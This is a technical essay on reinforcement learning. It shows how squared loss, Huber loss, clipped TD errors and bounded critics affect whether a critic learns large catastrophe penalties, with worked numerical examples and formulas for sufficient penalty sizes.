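# How Huber loss, gradient clipping and bounded critics limit the learning of very negative values

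## What a critic learns from a catastrophe penalty

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical feedback. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. Nobody tells it which action was right, so designers have to express what they want through the rewards. If they never want an outcome to happen, such as a robot falling down a staircase, they often attach a very large negative reward to it. This reward is the catastrophe penalty, and L is its size.

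A robot that falls down the stairs receives the penalty only after it has fallen. To turn away earlier, the agent needs an estimate of the reward, good or bad, that lies ahead. Many methods learn this estimate, called the critic, from experience. The penalty works only if the critic's values for dangerous actions become low enough that the agent avoids them. Several common engineering choices, which people make for good reasons, can hinder this.

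### Returns, targets and errors

A critic estimates the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes it as

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.99 a penalty of -1000 with fifty other rewards ahead of it still contributes about -605.

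A critic estimates the expected return either from a state, V(s), or from taking a particular action in a state, Q(s, a). The expected return is the average over everything that might follow, weighted by probability. If a catastrophe follows an action one time in a hundred, a hundredth of the penalty belongs in that action's value.

The critic could wait for the episode to end and then compare its estimate with the return that actually came. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, works from a single step instead. After moving from state s to state s′ with reward r, it forms a target

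y = r + γV(s′)

and moves V(s) a little way towards it. The gap y - V(s) is the TD error, δ. Since the target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, the critic learns partly from itself, and the field calls this bootstrapping. It is how a penalty comes to affect the values of states long before the catastrophe: the value of the last state before it drops, then the value of the state before that, and so on back. Mistakes travel by the same route. Suppose something holds the critic at -5 in a state whose true value is -9.01. With γ = 0.99, a state one step earlier that has no reward of its own then gets a target of -4.95, when it should get -8.92.

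### One gradient step

In a small problem the critic can be a table with one entry per state. In a large one it is usually a neural network, whose parameters θ serve all states at once. Training it takes a loss, a formula for how wrong an estimate is, and a rule for changing θ so that the loss falls. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their deep Q-network (DQN) on the squared difference between target and estimate. Their target uses the best available next action, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and they compute it with an earlier set of parameters, so that it counts as a constant while θ changes. With a factor of ½ for convenience, the loss and the resulting gradient step are

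loss = ½(y - Q(s, a; θ))² = ½δ²

θ ← θ + α · δ · ∇Q(s, a; θ)

Here α is the step size, and ∇Q is the gradient, which measures how much the estimate changes with each parameter. For a given ∇Q, the length of the step is proportional to the error and has no upper limit.

Suppose a critic's estimate is 0 and ordinary rewards are about 1. An ordinary reward gives an error of about 1. A penalty of -1000 gives an error of -1000, so the loss is about a million times its usual size and the gradient about a thousand times. If the critic is a single adjustable number and α is 0.01, the ordinary reward moves the estimate to about 0.01 and the penalty moves it to -10.

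### The two-action example

The smallest problem in which all this matters has one state and two actions, and the episode ends after either. The safe action pays 0. The risky action pays +1 with probability 0.99 and -1000 with probability 0.01. There is no next state, so the target is simply the reward and bootstrapping plays no part. The true mean of the risky action is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-1000) = 0.99 - 10 = -9.01

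so the safe action is better by a wide margin, although the risky one turns out better ninety-nine times in a hundred. The numbers are not outlandish. Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, built a test problem in which the starting state ends the episode at once with a reward of -1000 with probability 0.01, and otherwise leads into a random walk of 49 states.

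What does a critic trained with squared loss make of the risky action? Write v for its current estimate. On average, one update changes v by

α[0.99(1 - v) + 0.01(-1000 - v)] = α(-9.01 - v)

which is positive when v lies below -9.01, negative when v lies above it, and zero at -9.01 exactly. That value is the fixed point, where the critic stops moving on average. It coincides with the true mean, and an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate picks the safe one.

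Everything that can go wrong later upsets the balance between errors at the fixed point. At v = -9.01, each ordinary outcome has an error of +10.01 and each catastrophe an error of -990.99. After weighting by probability, the upward pull is 0.99 × 10.01 = 9.91 and the downward pull is 0.01 × 990.99 = 9.91. The squared loss gives the correct value because the rare error, which is the only thing holding the estimate down, counts at its full size.

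With a constant step size, though, the estimate keeps fluctuating around -9.01 rather than settling exactly there, because each catastrophe lowers it and each ordinary outcome raises it slightly. The outcomes of the risky action have a standard deviation of about 99.6, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 7 at α = 0.01. A run of 230 ordinary outcomes, which has a probability of about one in ten, raises the estimate from -9.01 to just above 0, where the critic ranks the two actions in the wrong order. At α = 0.001, the estimate's standard deviation falls to about 2.2, and the same reversal would take 2,303 ordinary outcomes in a row, which has a probability below one in ten billion. So even the critic with no limits needs a small step size to be reliable here, which makes it learn more slowly.

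The calculation also assumes that the critic keeps receiving outcomes of both actions. A real agent has to try the risky action often enough to encounter a catastrophe, and it has about a 37% chance of encountering none in the first hundred tries. Until one occurs, the critic's estimate for that action climbs towards +1, whatever the loss function. The example ignores this problem to isolate how the critic learns from the outcomes it receives.

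### Why practitioners install limits

A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so a step large enough to register an error of -1000 also changes the estimates for states unrelated to the catastrophe. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that large updates can move such a network into a region of high error. They also show that doubling the targets doubles the update to the last layer but quadruples the updates to the layers below, because those depend on the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both scale with the targets.

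Their experiment with a rare large target comes close to the catastrophe case. They trained a small network to turn the binary codes of whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 into the numbers themselves, but gave every thousandth sample a target of 65,535. Plain gradient descent on the squared loss did best with a step size of about 0.0003. That was small enough to keep the rare targets from disrupting training, but the network learned so slowly from the other samples that its error barely fell between the rare ones. When they rescaled the targets during training, the best step size was ten times larger. The contrast was milder than -1000 against +1, because the rare target was only 64 times the largest ordinary one.

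The same group measured gradient norms while a variant of DQN learned 57 Atari games, whose scores differ enormously in scale. With unmodified rewards, the typical norm varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single step size can suit all of them.

Theory also supports a limit for rewards with heavier tails than these. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) gives an example in which the error of ordinary TD learning doesn't shrink, and sometimes grows, even with a small step size and averaging over iterates. Capping the gradient's length at a carefully chosen sequence of values provably fixes this for linear critics, even when the rewards have infinite variance. The argument only partly applies to a catastrophe penalty, because a penalty of fixed size has finite variance. In the two-action example, plain squared loss does reach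 the right answer if α is small enough. The reasons for a limit are then convenience and speed, which are still strong reasons when training is expensive.

Patterson and colleagues also argue that squared loss is the wrong objective. They take the standard cliff problem, in which an agent walks along an edge and receives a large penalty for stepping off. The agent only needs to learn that stepping off is worse than walking on, so the exact size of the penalty is irrelevant. Squared loss nevertheless makes the critic use its limited capacity to predict that size accurately, at the expense of states where the actions are closer in value. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) add theoretical support by showing that mean absolute error, rather than the mean squared error that squared loss targets, is the better measure to reduce when limiting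 how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one.

The cliff argument holds for cliffs, where stepping off always brings the penalty, but it fails when an action leads to catastrophe only some of the time. In the two-action example, the ranking of the actions depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability, so a critic that badly misestimates the size can also misrank the actions.

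Limits are common for these reasons, and Patterson and colleagues list clipping rewards, errors and gradients among the usual remedies. In the original DQN work, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with -1, which let them use one step size for all their games. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell rewards of different sizes apart. A catastrophe penalty of -1000 would reach such a critic as -1, the same as a lost point in Pong. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of implementation choices, lists gradient clipping and the normalisation of value targets among the steps that publications do not always mention. Someone who builds a critic on an existing library may therefore inherit a limit without having chosen it.

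### Slowing, shifting and excluding

A limit can do three different things to the value a critic is supposed to learn, and they call for different repairs.

A limit on the critic's updates can slow its approach to the fixed point at -9.01 without moving that point. If the limit halves every update, ordinary and catastrophic alike, the upward and downward pulls at -9.01 are both half as strong and still cancel, but the critic takes twice as long to get there. A smaller step size has the same effect. At α = 0.01 the average distance to -9.01 halves about every 69 updates, and at α = 0.001 about every 693. More training fixes this, if there is time for it.

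The limit can shift the fixed point if it reduces the catastrophe's pull on the estimate by a larger factor than the pull of ordinary outcomes. The upward pull is then stronger at the correct value of -9.01, so the estimate rises until the two pulls balance. More training only brings the critic closer to this wrong value. If it is above 0, the agent will choose the risky action, and the training curves may look healthy while it learns to do so.

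A bounded critic can exclude the value altogether. If its output cannot go below -5, it will never give -9.01, whatever the data and the loss. A categorical critic has such a floor by design because it assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns. Designers choose the range of that set to bracket the returns they find plausible, as *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) describes, so the range may easily leave out the return from a catastrophe. The decision can still be correct, because an estimate of -5 is about four points too high but still ranks the risky action below the safe one.

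These effects can be hard to distinguish by looking only at the critic's output. A critic that outputs -3 when training stops may still be moving toward -9.01, may have converged to a shifted fixed point, or may be held at a lower bound. A single limit can also have more than one of these effects.

The limit may apply to each outcome's error before averaging, or to the average error over all outcomes. The two generally give different results, so the critic can learn different values even when the threshold is the same. Patterson and colleagues make this distinction for the Huber loss, whose gradient stops growing once the error passes a threshold. Their proposed objective applies the Huber function to the average error in each state, and they conclude that, in the practical version of their method, the function matters mainly during learning and not in the final solution. Common DQN-style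 code applies it to each TD error separately. Patterson and colleagues regard the fixed point of that update as an open question in general, though we can calculate it by hand for a problem as small as the two-action example.

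## How negative the critic's values need to be

A limit that stops a critic at -50 does no harm in a problem where -20 is low enough. The damage depends on how large a penalty the problem requires. A designer can estimate that penalty before choosing a loss or an output range, using the agent's gain from taking the risk, the probability of catastrophe, the discount factor and the delay before the penalty arrives.

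### A single decision

Suppose a risky action gains g with probability 1 - p and costs L with probability p, while the safe action is worth 0. The risky action has the lower mean if

(1 - p)g - pL < 0, that is, if L > g(1 - p)/p

In the two-action example, the gain g is 1 and the probability p of a catastrophe is 0.01, so the penalty L must exceed 99. The actual penalty is 1,000, about ten times that. The threshold is the gain multiplied by the odds against a catastrophe, so for small p it grows as 1/p. With g still at 1, it is 999 for a risk of one in a thousand and 999,999 for one in a million. If the safe action is worth b instead of 0, the condition becomes L > [(1 - p)g - b]/p. In the example, a safe action worth -1 raises the threshold from 99 to 199.

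The designer chooses p in this formula. It is the smallest risk that the agent should refuse for a gain of g, because a penalty large enough to deter that risk also deters every greater one. Rescaling the rewards doesn't remove the difficulty. Dividing them all by 1,000 turns a penalty of -1,000 into a manageable -1, but it also reduces the gain that the penalty has to outweigh from 1 to 0.001.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied the same calculation to published reward functions for self-driving cars. It looked for the crash probability at which attempting a trip has the same expected return as leaving the car parked. Nine reward functions, one of them from a racing game, allowed the comparison. Seven of them give a higher return to a trip that ends in a crash at the halfway point than to staying parked, so no crash probability would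 make parking preferable. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving has the higher expected return for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

If a successful 10 km trip is worth 1 and one collision per million kilometres is tolerable, there are about 100,000 successful trips for each crash. A realistic penalty might therefore need to be about 100,000.

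A penalty also sets a threshold on risk rather than allowing a limited amount of it. In the two-action example, the best policy always takes the risky action if L is below 99 and never takes it if L is above 99. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give a small example in which the designer allows some risk. Only one exact penalty makes the desired mixture of safe and unsafe actions optimal, and at that penalty every other mixture is just as good, including one that is certain to fail. They conclude that penalties alone suit problems where the agent should avoid failure altogether, but not those where it may fail occasionally.

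### Delay and repetition

When the penalty comes t steps after the decision, discounting multiplies it by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps leaves 37% of the penalty, so if the gain is still immediate, the threshold in the two-action example rises from 99 to about 270. At γ = 0.9, the same delay leaves less than 0.003%, and the threshold is 3.7 million.

The relevant delay is the time between the agent's last chance to avoid the catastrophe and the penalty. A robot that has tipped over the edge of a staircase can no longer prevent the fall, so withholding the penalty until the robot hits the floor only weakens the signal. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, if the designer can identify it.

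Repetition matters even more than delay. A penalty of 1,000 that the agent receives once, as the episode ends, gives that moment a return of -1,000. If the agent instead stays in the failed state and receives -1,000 at every step, the return is

-1,000 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = -1,000/(1 - γ)

which is -100,000 at γ = 0.99. Both conventions are in use. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, charge a cost C at every step after a safety violation, and their algorithm puts the total, -C/(1 - γ), directly into the critic's target. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead ends the episode with a single reward of -1/(1 - γ) and pays +1 for each safe step, which keeps every value between -100 and +100 if γ is 0.99. Someone who copies a penalty from one kind of implementation into the other changes its effect a hundredfold at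 that discount factor.

### Sufficient penalties for whole sequences

An agent that makes a sequence of decisions can collect rewards before the catastrophe, and the penalty has to outweigh those too. Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty size that is sufficient in deterministic problems. They call a state irrecoverable if every course of action from it ends in a violation, and assume that the violation comes within H steps of reaching such a state. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

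The proof compares the best unsafe future with the worst safe one. At best, an unsafe action brings r_max for H steps and then -C forever. At worst, a safe action brings r_min forever. The unsafe action is worse if

[r_max(1 - γ^H) - Cγ^H]/(1 - γ) < r_min/(1 - γ)

which rearranges to

C > (r_max - r_min)/γ^H - r_max

With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the values used in the experiments, and rewards between 0 and 1, the condition becomes C > 0.106, which corresponds to a one-time penalty of about 10.6. This is enough because ten discounted rewards of 1 add up to 9.56, and a penalty of 10.6 that comes ten steps later also has a discounted size of about 9.56. If ordinary rewards can be as low as -1, the one-time penalty must exceed 121, because the agent might otherwise prefer a quick catastrophe to a long safe future with negative rewards.

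The proof is off by one step. The assumption counts H steps from the first irrecoverable state, but the proof counts them from the action that leads there, one step earlier. In the worst case the agent therefore collects one more reward than the proof allows, so the exponent should be H + 1. A designer can correct for this by adding one step to H, which raises the single payment in the numerical case from 10.6 to 11.7.

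Randomness has a much larger effect on how negative the critic's values need to be. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which a safe action carries a risk below p, and any other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula requires qγ^H to be greater than p, but they note that q cannot exceed p. With non-negative rewards, no penalty can then satisfy the condition, because one action's risk may be just below p and another's just above it. The closer the two risks are, the larger the penalty needed to make the safer action preferable.

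The derivation works if there is a gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions. Suppose safe actions carry a risk of at most 0.001, and unsafe ones lead to a violation within ten steps with a probability of at least 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 123, which is equivalent to a one-time penalty of about 12,300. The single-decision formula gives a similar figure of 9,900 (100 × 99), because the gain at stake is now all future rewards, which can total up to 100. With the same rewards and discount factor, the required penalty therefore rises from about 11 when an unsafe action always ends in catastrophe to over 12,000 when it does so one time in a hundred.

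Other papers have adopted this deterministic reasoning. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses it to set a threshold for the critic in offline learning, where the agent learns from recorded data. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives its penalty from a similar assumption that a violation becomes inevitable within a fixed number of steps. Such a penalty is large enough in a deterministic problem, but it may be much too small in traffic, where a dangerous manoeuvre usually ends safely.

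Massiani and colleagues prove that in a deterministic problem with a bound on the time to failure, some finite penalty is always enough, and any larger one leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Their formula, like that of Thomas and colleagues, contains a factor of 1/γ^T, where T is the longest time to failure. They also show that the necessary penalty depends strongly on the ordinary rewards. In a simulated satellite problem with γ = 0.6, a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect that reward even when it could no longer avoid failure. When the satellite was rewarded only in the stable target state, any penalty above zero was enough. Redesigning the ordinary rewards can therefore help the critic more than any change to the critic.

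### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their setting has no discounting, and randomness is part of it from the start. The result, which they call the Minmax penalty, is the lower of R_min and

(R_min - R_max) × D / K

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. K stands here for controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. K is 1 in a deterministic problem and approaches 0 as outcomes depend less on what the agent does.

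Their simplest case is a short chain of states. The agent can reach the goal in two steps, with a reward of -1 for each, or enter an unsafe state in one step. Here D is 2, K is 1, R_min is -1 and R_max is 0, so the formula gives -2. This matches a direct calculation, since the rewards on the safe route total -2 and the unsafe state's reward must be lower than that. R_max is 0 because the end states give a reward of 0. A designer who overlooks them and enters -1 for both R_min and R_max gets -1, which is not negative enough.

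In the two-action example, D is 1 and K, the difference between the two actions' probabilities of a safe ending, is 0.01. With ordinary rewards of 0 and 1, the formula gives a penalty of -100. The exact threshold is -99, because the agent gets the gain only when no catastrophe occurs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any penalty milder than theirs leads to unsafe behaviour, but -99.5 is milder and still makes the safe action better. The formula's penalty is therefore sufficient in this example, but slightly larger than necessary.

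They propose estimating the penalty during training as the gap between the critic's lowest and highest values, because nobody knows D and K in advance in a realistic problem. In a gridworld with lava, the learned penalty grew as the agent's moves became more random. In a simulated navigation task, the method failed far less often than three standard algorithms but earned lower returns. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, use the same gap and report safe policies in continuous control tasks.

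The shortcut omits the division by K, which is a serious problem when catastrophes are rare. Suppose the environment in the two-action example only marks the catastrophe as unsafe and lets this method set the penalty. The value of the starting state cannot fall below 0, because the safe action is always available, and it cannot rise above 1. The estimated penalty therefore stays at about 1, a hundredth of what the problem requires, and the agent keeps taking the risky action. The method also depends on the critic having learned its low values correctly. If a limit keeps those values too high, the gap narrows and the penalty shrinks.

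### From the penalty to the critic's range

Once we know the size of the penalty, we can calculate the range of possible returns. If the agent receives a penalty of -L once, at the end of an episode, every catastrophic return is at least a weighted average of -L and r_min/(1 - γ). The lowest possible return is therefore the lower of those two numbers. With L = 1,000, ordinary rewards between -1 and 1, and γ = 0.99, returns lie between -1,000 and 100.

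A critic that estimates the mean may seem to need much less, since the true value of the risky action in the two-action example is only -9.01. But that example has no next state. Suppose that, instead of bringing the penalty at once, the risky action leads with probability 0.01 to a state from which the catastrophe always follows one step later. The critic now has to learn the penalty in that state, and the risky action's target contains the critic's estimate v for it. The average target is

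0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × v

which is negative only if v is below -100. A critic that cannot go below -50 would put the risky action at about +0.5, and the agent would take it. So the critic's floor has to lie below the break-even value of the doomed state, even though the decision itself turns on a value close to zero. A categorical critic needs similar room in the original example as well, because it has to assign probability to the catastrophic return itself.

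Choosing an enormous penalty to be safe can hurt learning. In the lava gridworld, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties made learning slower, and Thomas and colleagues saw fewer violations but slower growth in reward when they raised C. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on learning under safety constraints, notes that large penalty coefficients can increase the variance of gradients and make agents overly conservative. Knox and colleagues discuss the related objection that an agent which drives badly may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then never improve. They suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent gets better. A critic trained this way needs enough range for the final penalty, even if the early training data never come near it.

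Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They also caution that their guarantee no longer holds for a neural network, because the values of safe and doomed states are not independent there. It is therefore sensible to set the penalty somewhat above the calculated minimum, but making it several orders of magnitude larger makes learning harder for little benefit.

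### When the right order is enough

The cliff argument of Patterson and colleagues suggests that a critic may need far less precision than these ranges imply. In their version of the problem, each step gives a reward of -1, so walking on is worth -12 if the goal is 12 steps away. If the critic values stepping off the cliff at -20 when the true value is about -1,000, its error is 980, but the agent still correctly chooses to walk on.

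How much error the ranking can tolerate depends on the probability of catastrophe. For a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, the single-decision formula gives:

| Probability of catastrophe | Penalty must exceed | True mean of the risky action | Ranking survives if the critic understates the penalty by a factor of up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | -499.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 9 | -99.1 | 111 |
| 0.01 | 99 | -9.01 | 10.1 |
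| 0.002 | 499 | -1.002 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 999 | -0.001 | 1.001 |

The ordering argument holds at the top of the table but fails towards the bottom. When the probability is one half, a critic can miss almost the entire penalty and still rank the actions correctly, but when it is 0.002, the ranking fails once the critic misses slightly more than half of the penalty.

Both situations can occur in one problem. Suppose wind on the cliff gives each of ten steps along the edge a 0.1% chance of a fatal gust, and a detour that avoids the wind takes two extra steps. The chance of a fall along the edge is about 1%, so with a penalty of 1,000 the expected loss is about 10, and the detour is clearly better. If the critic values a fall at only -100, the expected loss appears to be about 1, and the agent walks along the edge. The same critic still ranks deliberately stepping off as the worst action at every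 point on the path, so testing only that choice would not reveal the error.

The size of a negative value also matters when the agent has to choose between harms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes driving rewards that scale the collision penalty with the damage or with the speed at impact. Suppose braking leads to a certain minor collision worth -100, while swerving has a 5% chance of a serious one worth -5,000. Swerving has an expected value of -250, so the car should brake. A critic that values the serious collision at -1,000 would value swerving at -50, so the car would swerve, even though the critic still ranks the serious collision as worse than the minor one. If both harms lie below the lowest value the critic can output, it values them equally. The Minmax penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it treats all unsafe states as equally bad.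 Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting the penalty by the severity of the harm.

The ordering argument also depends on the agent always picking the action with the highest value. Many algorithms reward some randomness in the agent's choices, with a weight called the temperature. In a single decision between two actions, such an agent takes the risky one with probability 1/(1 + e^(d/τ)), where d is the difference in value and τ is the temperature. In the two-action example d is 9.01, so at τ = 1 the agent takes the risky action about once in 8,000 decisions. If a limit holds the critic's estimate for the risky action at -0.5, the order is still right, but the agent takes that action 38% of the time. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) also found, in a cliff task, that the smallest safe penalty rose with the temperature and that a high enough temperature made any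 fixed penalty too small.

Some safety mechanisms use the value itself rather than comparing actions. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that considers rewards as low as -L possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a fixed threshold. This agent is theoretical and reasons over possible environments. If a similar trigger used a learned critic, a limit that kept the critic's estimates above the threshold would disable the trigger, even if the critic ranked every action correctly.

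## Huber loss and clipped errors

The Huber loss limits how strongly a critic reacts to any single error. It treats small errors like squared loss, but once the error passes the Huber threshold c, the loss grows only in proportion to it:

loss = ½δ² if |δ| ≤ c

loss = c|δ| - ½c² if |δ| > c

The second formula is a straight line of slope c that continues the parabola of the first. For a critic that consists of a single number v, one gradient step is therefore

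v ← v + α · clip(δ, -c, c)

where clip returns δ itself if it lies between -c and c, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits. At c = 1, errors of -2 and -1000 lead to exactly the same update.

Instead of using Huber loss, some DQN programs clip the TD error to the range from -1 to 1 before multiplying it by the gradient of Q. This gives the same update as Huber loss with c = 1. According to the general text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the 2015 version of DQN clipped the error this way, and modern implementations usually use Huber loss itself. If the code clips the error first and then squares it, the loss is flat beyond the threshold, so an error of -1000 has a gradient of zero and the critic learns nothing from the catastrophe.

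Definitions also differ by a constant factor. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, divide the whole loss by c. Their gradient levels off at 1 whatever c is, so raising c shrinks the gradient for small errors but not for very large ones. The factor doesn't affect the values the critic converges to, but it changes how fast the critic converges, so a step size tuned for one definition may be wrong for the other.

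### How long a certain penalty takes

Suppose an action always brings the penalty of -1000, the critic starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. Under Huber loss with c = 1, each update lowers the estimate by 0.1 until the error has shrunk to 1, which takes 9,990 updates. Under squared loss, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the error falls below 1 after 66 updates.

In general, the clipped phase lasts about (L - c)/(αc) updates, so doubling the penalty roughly doubles its length. Under squared loss, doubling the penalty adds only about seven updates at this step size. These counts include only updates on the catastrophic outcome. If the critic trains on one transition at a time and one in a thousand is catastrophic, it needs about ten million updates in total to make 9,990 on the catastrophic outcome.

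The delay doesn't multiply along a sequence of states. A state one step before the catastrophe has a target of 0.99 times the next state's estimate, and that target falls by about 0.1 per update. If both states receive the same number of updates, the earlier state's estimate falls at almost the same rate and stays within about 1 of its target.

If an action always leads to the penalty, the agent often learns to avoid it long before the critic has learned the penalty's size, because the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly. A safe action worth 0 ranks above the catastrophic one after the first update. If the best alternative is worth -50, the critic needs about 500 updates. More training also corrects any remaining error, because the outcome is always -1000 and every update moves the estimate toward it.

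### Where the critic settles when the penalty is rare

The two-action example has such an opposing pull, which squared loss balances at the correct value of -9.01. With c = 1, clipping reduces both the ordinary error and the catastrophic one to a size of 1, which leaves an upward pull of 0.99 and a downward pull of 0.01. At a step size of 0.1, the estimate then rises by 0.098 per update on average, so a critic that starts at the correct value passes zero after about 92 updates.

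The rise ends close to the ordinary reward g. There the error of an ordinary outcome, g - v, is small enough to escape clipping, while a catastrophe still counts as -c. The average update is zero when

(1 - p)(g - v) = pc, that is, when v = g - cp/(1 - p)

With g = 1, p = 0.01 and c = 1, the fixed point is 1 - 1/99, or about +0.99. The critic's estimate for the risky action is therefore almost the action's full ordinary reward, and is higher than its estimate for the safe action.

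The size of the penalty, L, doesn't appear in this formula. With c = 1, any penalty above about 0.01 leads to the same fixed point. If a designer sees the agent taking the risk and raises the penalty from 1,000 to a million, the fixed point stays the same. A 1% chance of losing 10 also gets the same value as a 1% chance of losing 1,000.

For the critic to prefer the safe action, cp/(1 - p) must exceed g, so that

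c > g(1 - p)/p

which is 99 in the example. The same expression gave the smallest sufficient penalty for a single decision. Both the penalty and the Huber threshold have to exceed it, and a designer who has calculated the first has also calculated the second. Once c reaches 991, the catastrophic error at -9.01 is no longer above the threshold, and the critic learns the true mean.

| Huber threshold c | Updates to come within 1 of a certain -1000 (α = 0.1) | Fixed point in the two-action example | Action the critic prefers |
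|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,990 | +0.99 | risky |
| 10 | 1,012 | +0.90 | risky |
| 100 | 134 | -0.01 | safe, barely |
| 200 | 91 | -1.02 | safe |
| 500 | 69 | -4.05 | safe |
| none (squared loss) | 66 | -9.01 | safe |

The two middle columns show that raising c from 1 to 10 removes nine tenths of the delay for a penalty that is certain to occur but barely moves the fixed point for a rare one. A designer who tests only the first case could therefore conclude that c = 10 works well in both.

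A threshold of 200 is a possible compromise. It cuts the catastrophe's gradient to about a fifth of its value under squared loss and still ranks the actions correctly, but the margin between them shrinks from 9.01 to 1.02, which leaves less room for other errors. Rarer catastrophes require a larger threshold, which must exceed 499 at a probability of 0.002.

The threshold c is meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 while leaving c at 1 has the same effect on the fixed point as raising c to 1,000. The critic then learns the correct mean of -0.00901, but it has to distinguish that value from the safe action's 0. Anyone who changes the reward scale of an existing program should therefore recalculate the threshold.

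*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) works through the same calculation with a rare reward instead of a rare penalty. Its risky action gives 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, so the mean is 1. A Huber loss with c = 1 puts the estimate at 1/99, or about 0.01. In both problems, the estimate is 1/99 away from the common outcome, in the direction of the rare one. The paper's safe action gives 2, so squared loss and Huber loss both lead to the right choice, and the paper presents the case as a problem of value estimation, not policy failure. When the rare outcome is a penalty, the same bias hides it and changes the choice. The paper's experiments on replayed data all use squared loss.

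### Why the wrong value looks healthy

The shift would be hard to notice in a training log. The average Huber loss is about 10.0 at the fixed point of +0.99 and 19.3 at the correct value of -9.01, so someone who compares critics by their training loss would pick the wrong one. Feng and Wu (2020) prove more generally, in *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, that minimising the Huber loss does not guarantee that a model learns the mean, even with unlimited data.

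The estimate also varies little. At a step size of 0.01, its standard deviation around +0.99 is about 0.007, a thousandth of the figure for squared loss. Repeated runs agree closely, and it is easy to mistake this agreement for accuracy.

Averaging over a minibatch doesn't remove the bias, because the usual code applies the loss to each transition before averaging. Moving the penalty to a later state doesn't help either, because the bias arises where the chance event happens. In the variant of the example with a doomed state, the critic slowly learns that state's value correctly, since the penalty is certain there. But one step earlier, reaching the doomed state is a rare outcome with a large error. The loss clips that error, so the risky action's value still ends up at about +0.99.

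The gap is larger if the agent can repeat the risky action until a catastrophe ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, always taking the risky action has a true value of about -453, but a critic with c = 1 settles at about +99 because it deducts only 0.01 per step for the risk.

### When catastrophe is likelier than not

The formula for the fixed point holds for probabilities below one half. Above that, the catastrophe becomes the common outcome, and the estimate settles near it:

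v = -L + c(1 - p)/p

With p = 0.6 and c = 1, the critic settles at -999.3, although the true mean is -599.6, so it now overstates the expected loss. An agent relying on this estimate would choose a certain loss of 700 over the gamble, which is worse by about 100 on average. At p = 0.5, the two clipped errors cancel on average everywhere between -999 and 0, so the estimate can drift anywhere in that range.

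The jump at one half occurs because the Huber loss resembles absolute error when c is small. The median minimises absolute error, and the median of two outcomes is the likelier one. The jump also makes training on extra copies of catastrophes a poor remedy. As their share of the training data rises towards a half, the estimate falls only from 0.99 to 0, then drops to almost -1000 just above a half.

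### Clipping before or after averaging

All these results depend on clipping each sampled error δ before averaging, which means minimizing the average of H(δ), where H is the Huber function. Patterson and colleagues' objective, the mean Huber Bellman error, first averages δ within each state, then applies H and sums over states.

In the two-action example, the average error at an estimate v is -9.01 - v. Both this error and its Huber loss are zero at v = -9.01, whatever the threshold c. The threshold now affects only how fast the estimate approaches the mean. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.1, exact updates from 0 come within 1 of the mean after 81 steps, compared with 21 for squared loss. Patterson and colleagues state the general result that if the critic can store a separate value for every state, the squared, absolute and Huber versions of this objective all have the true expected return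 as their solution.

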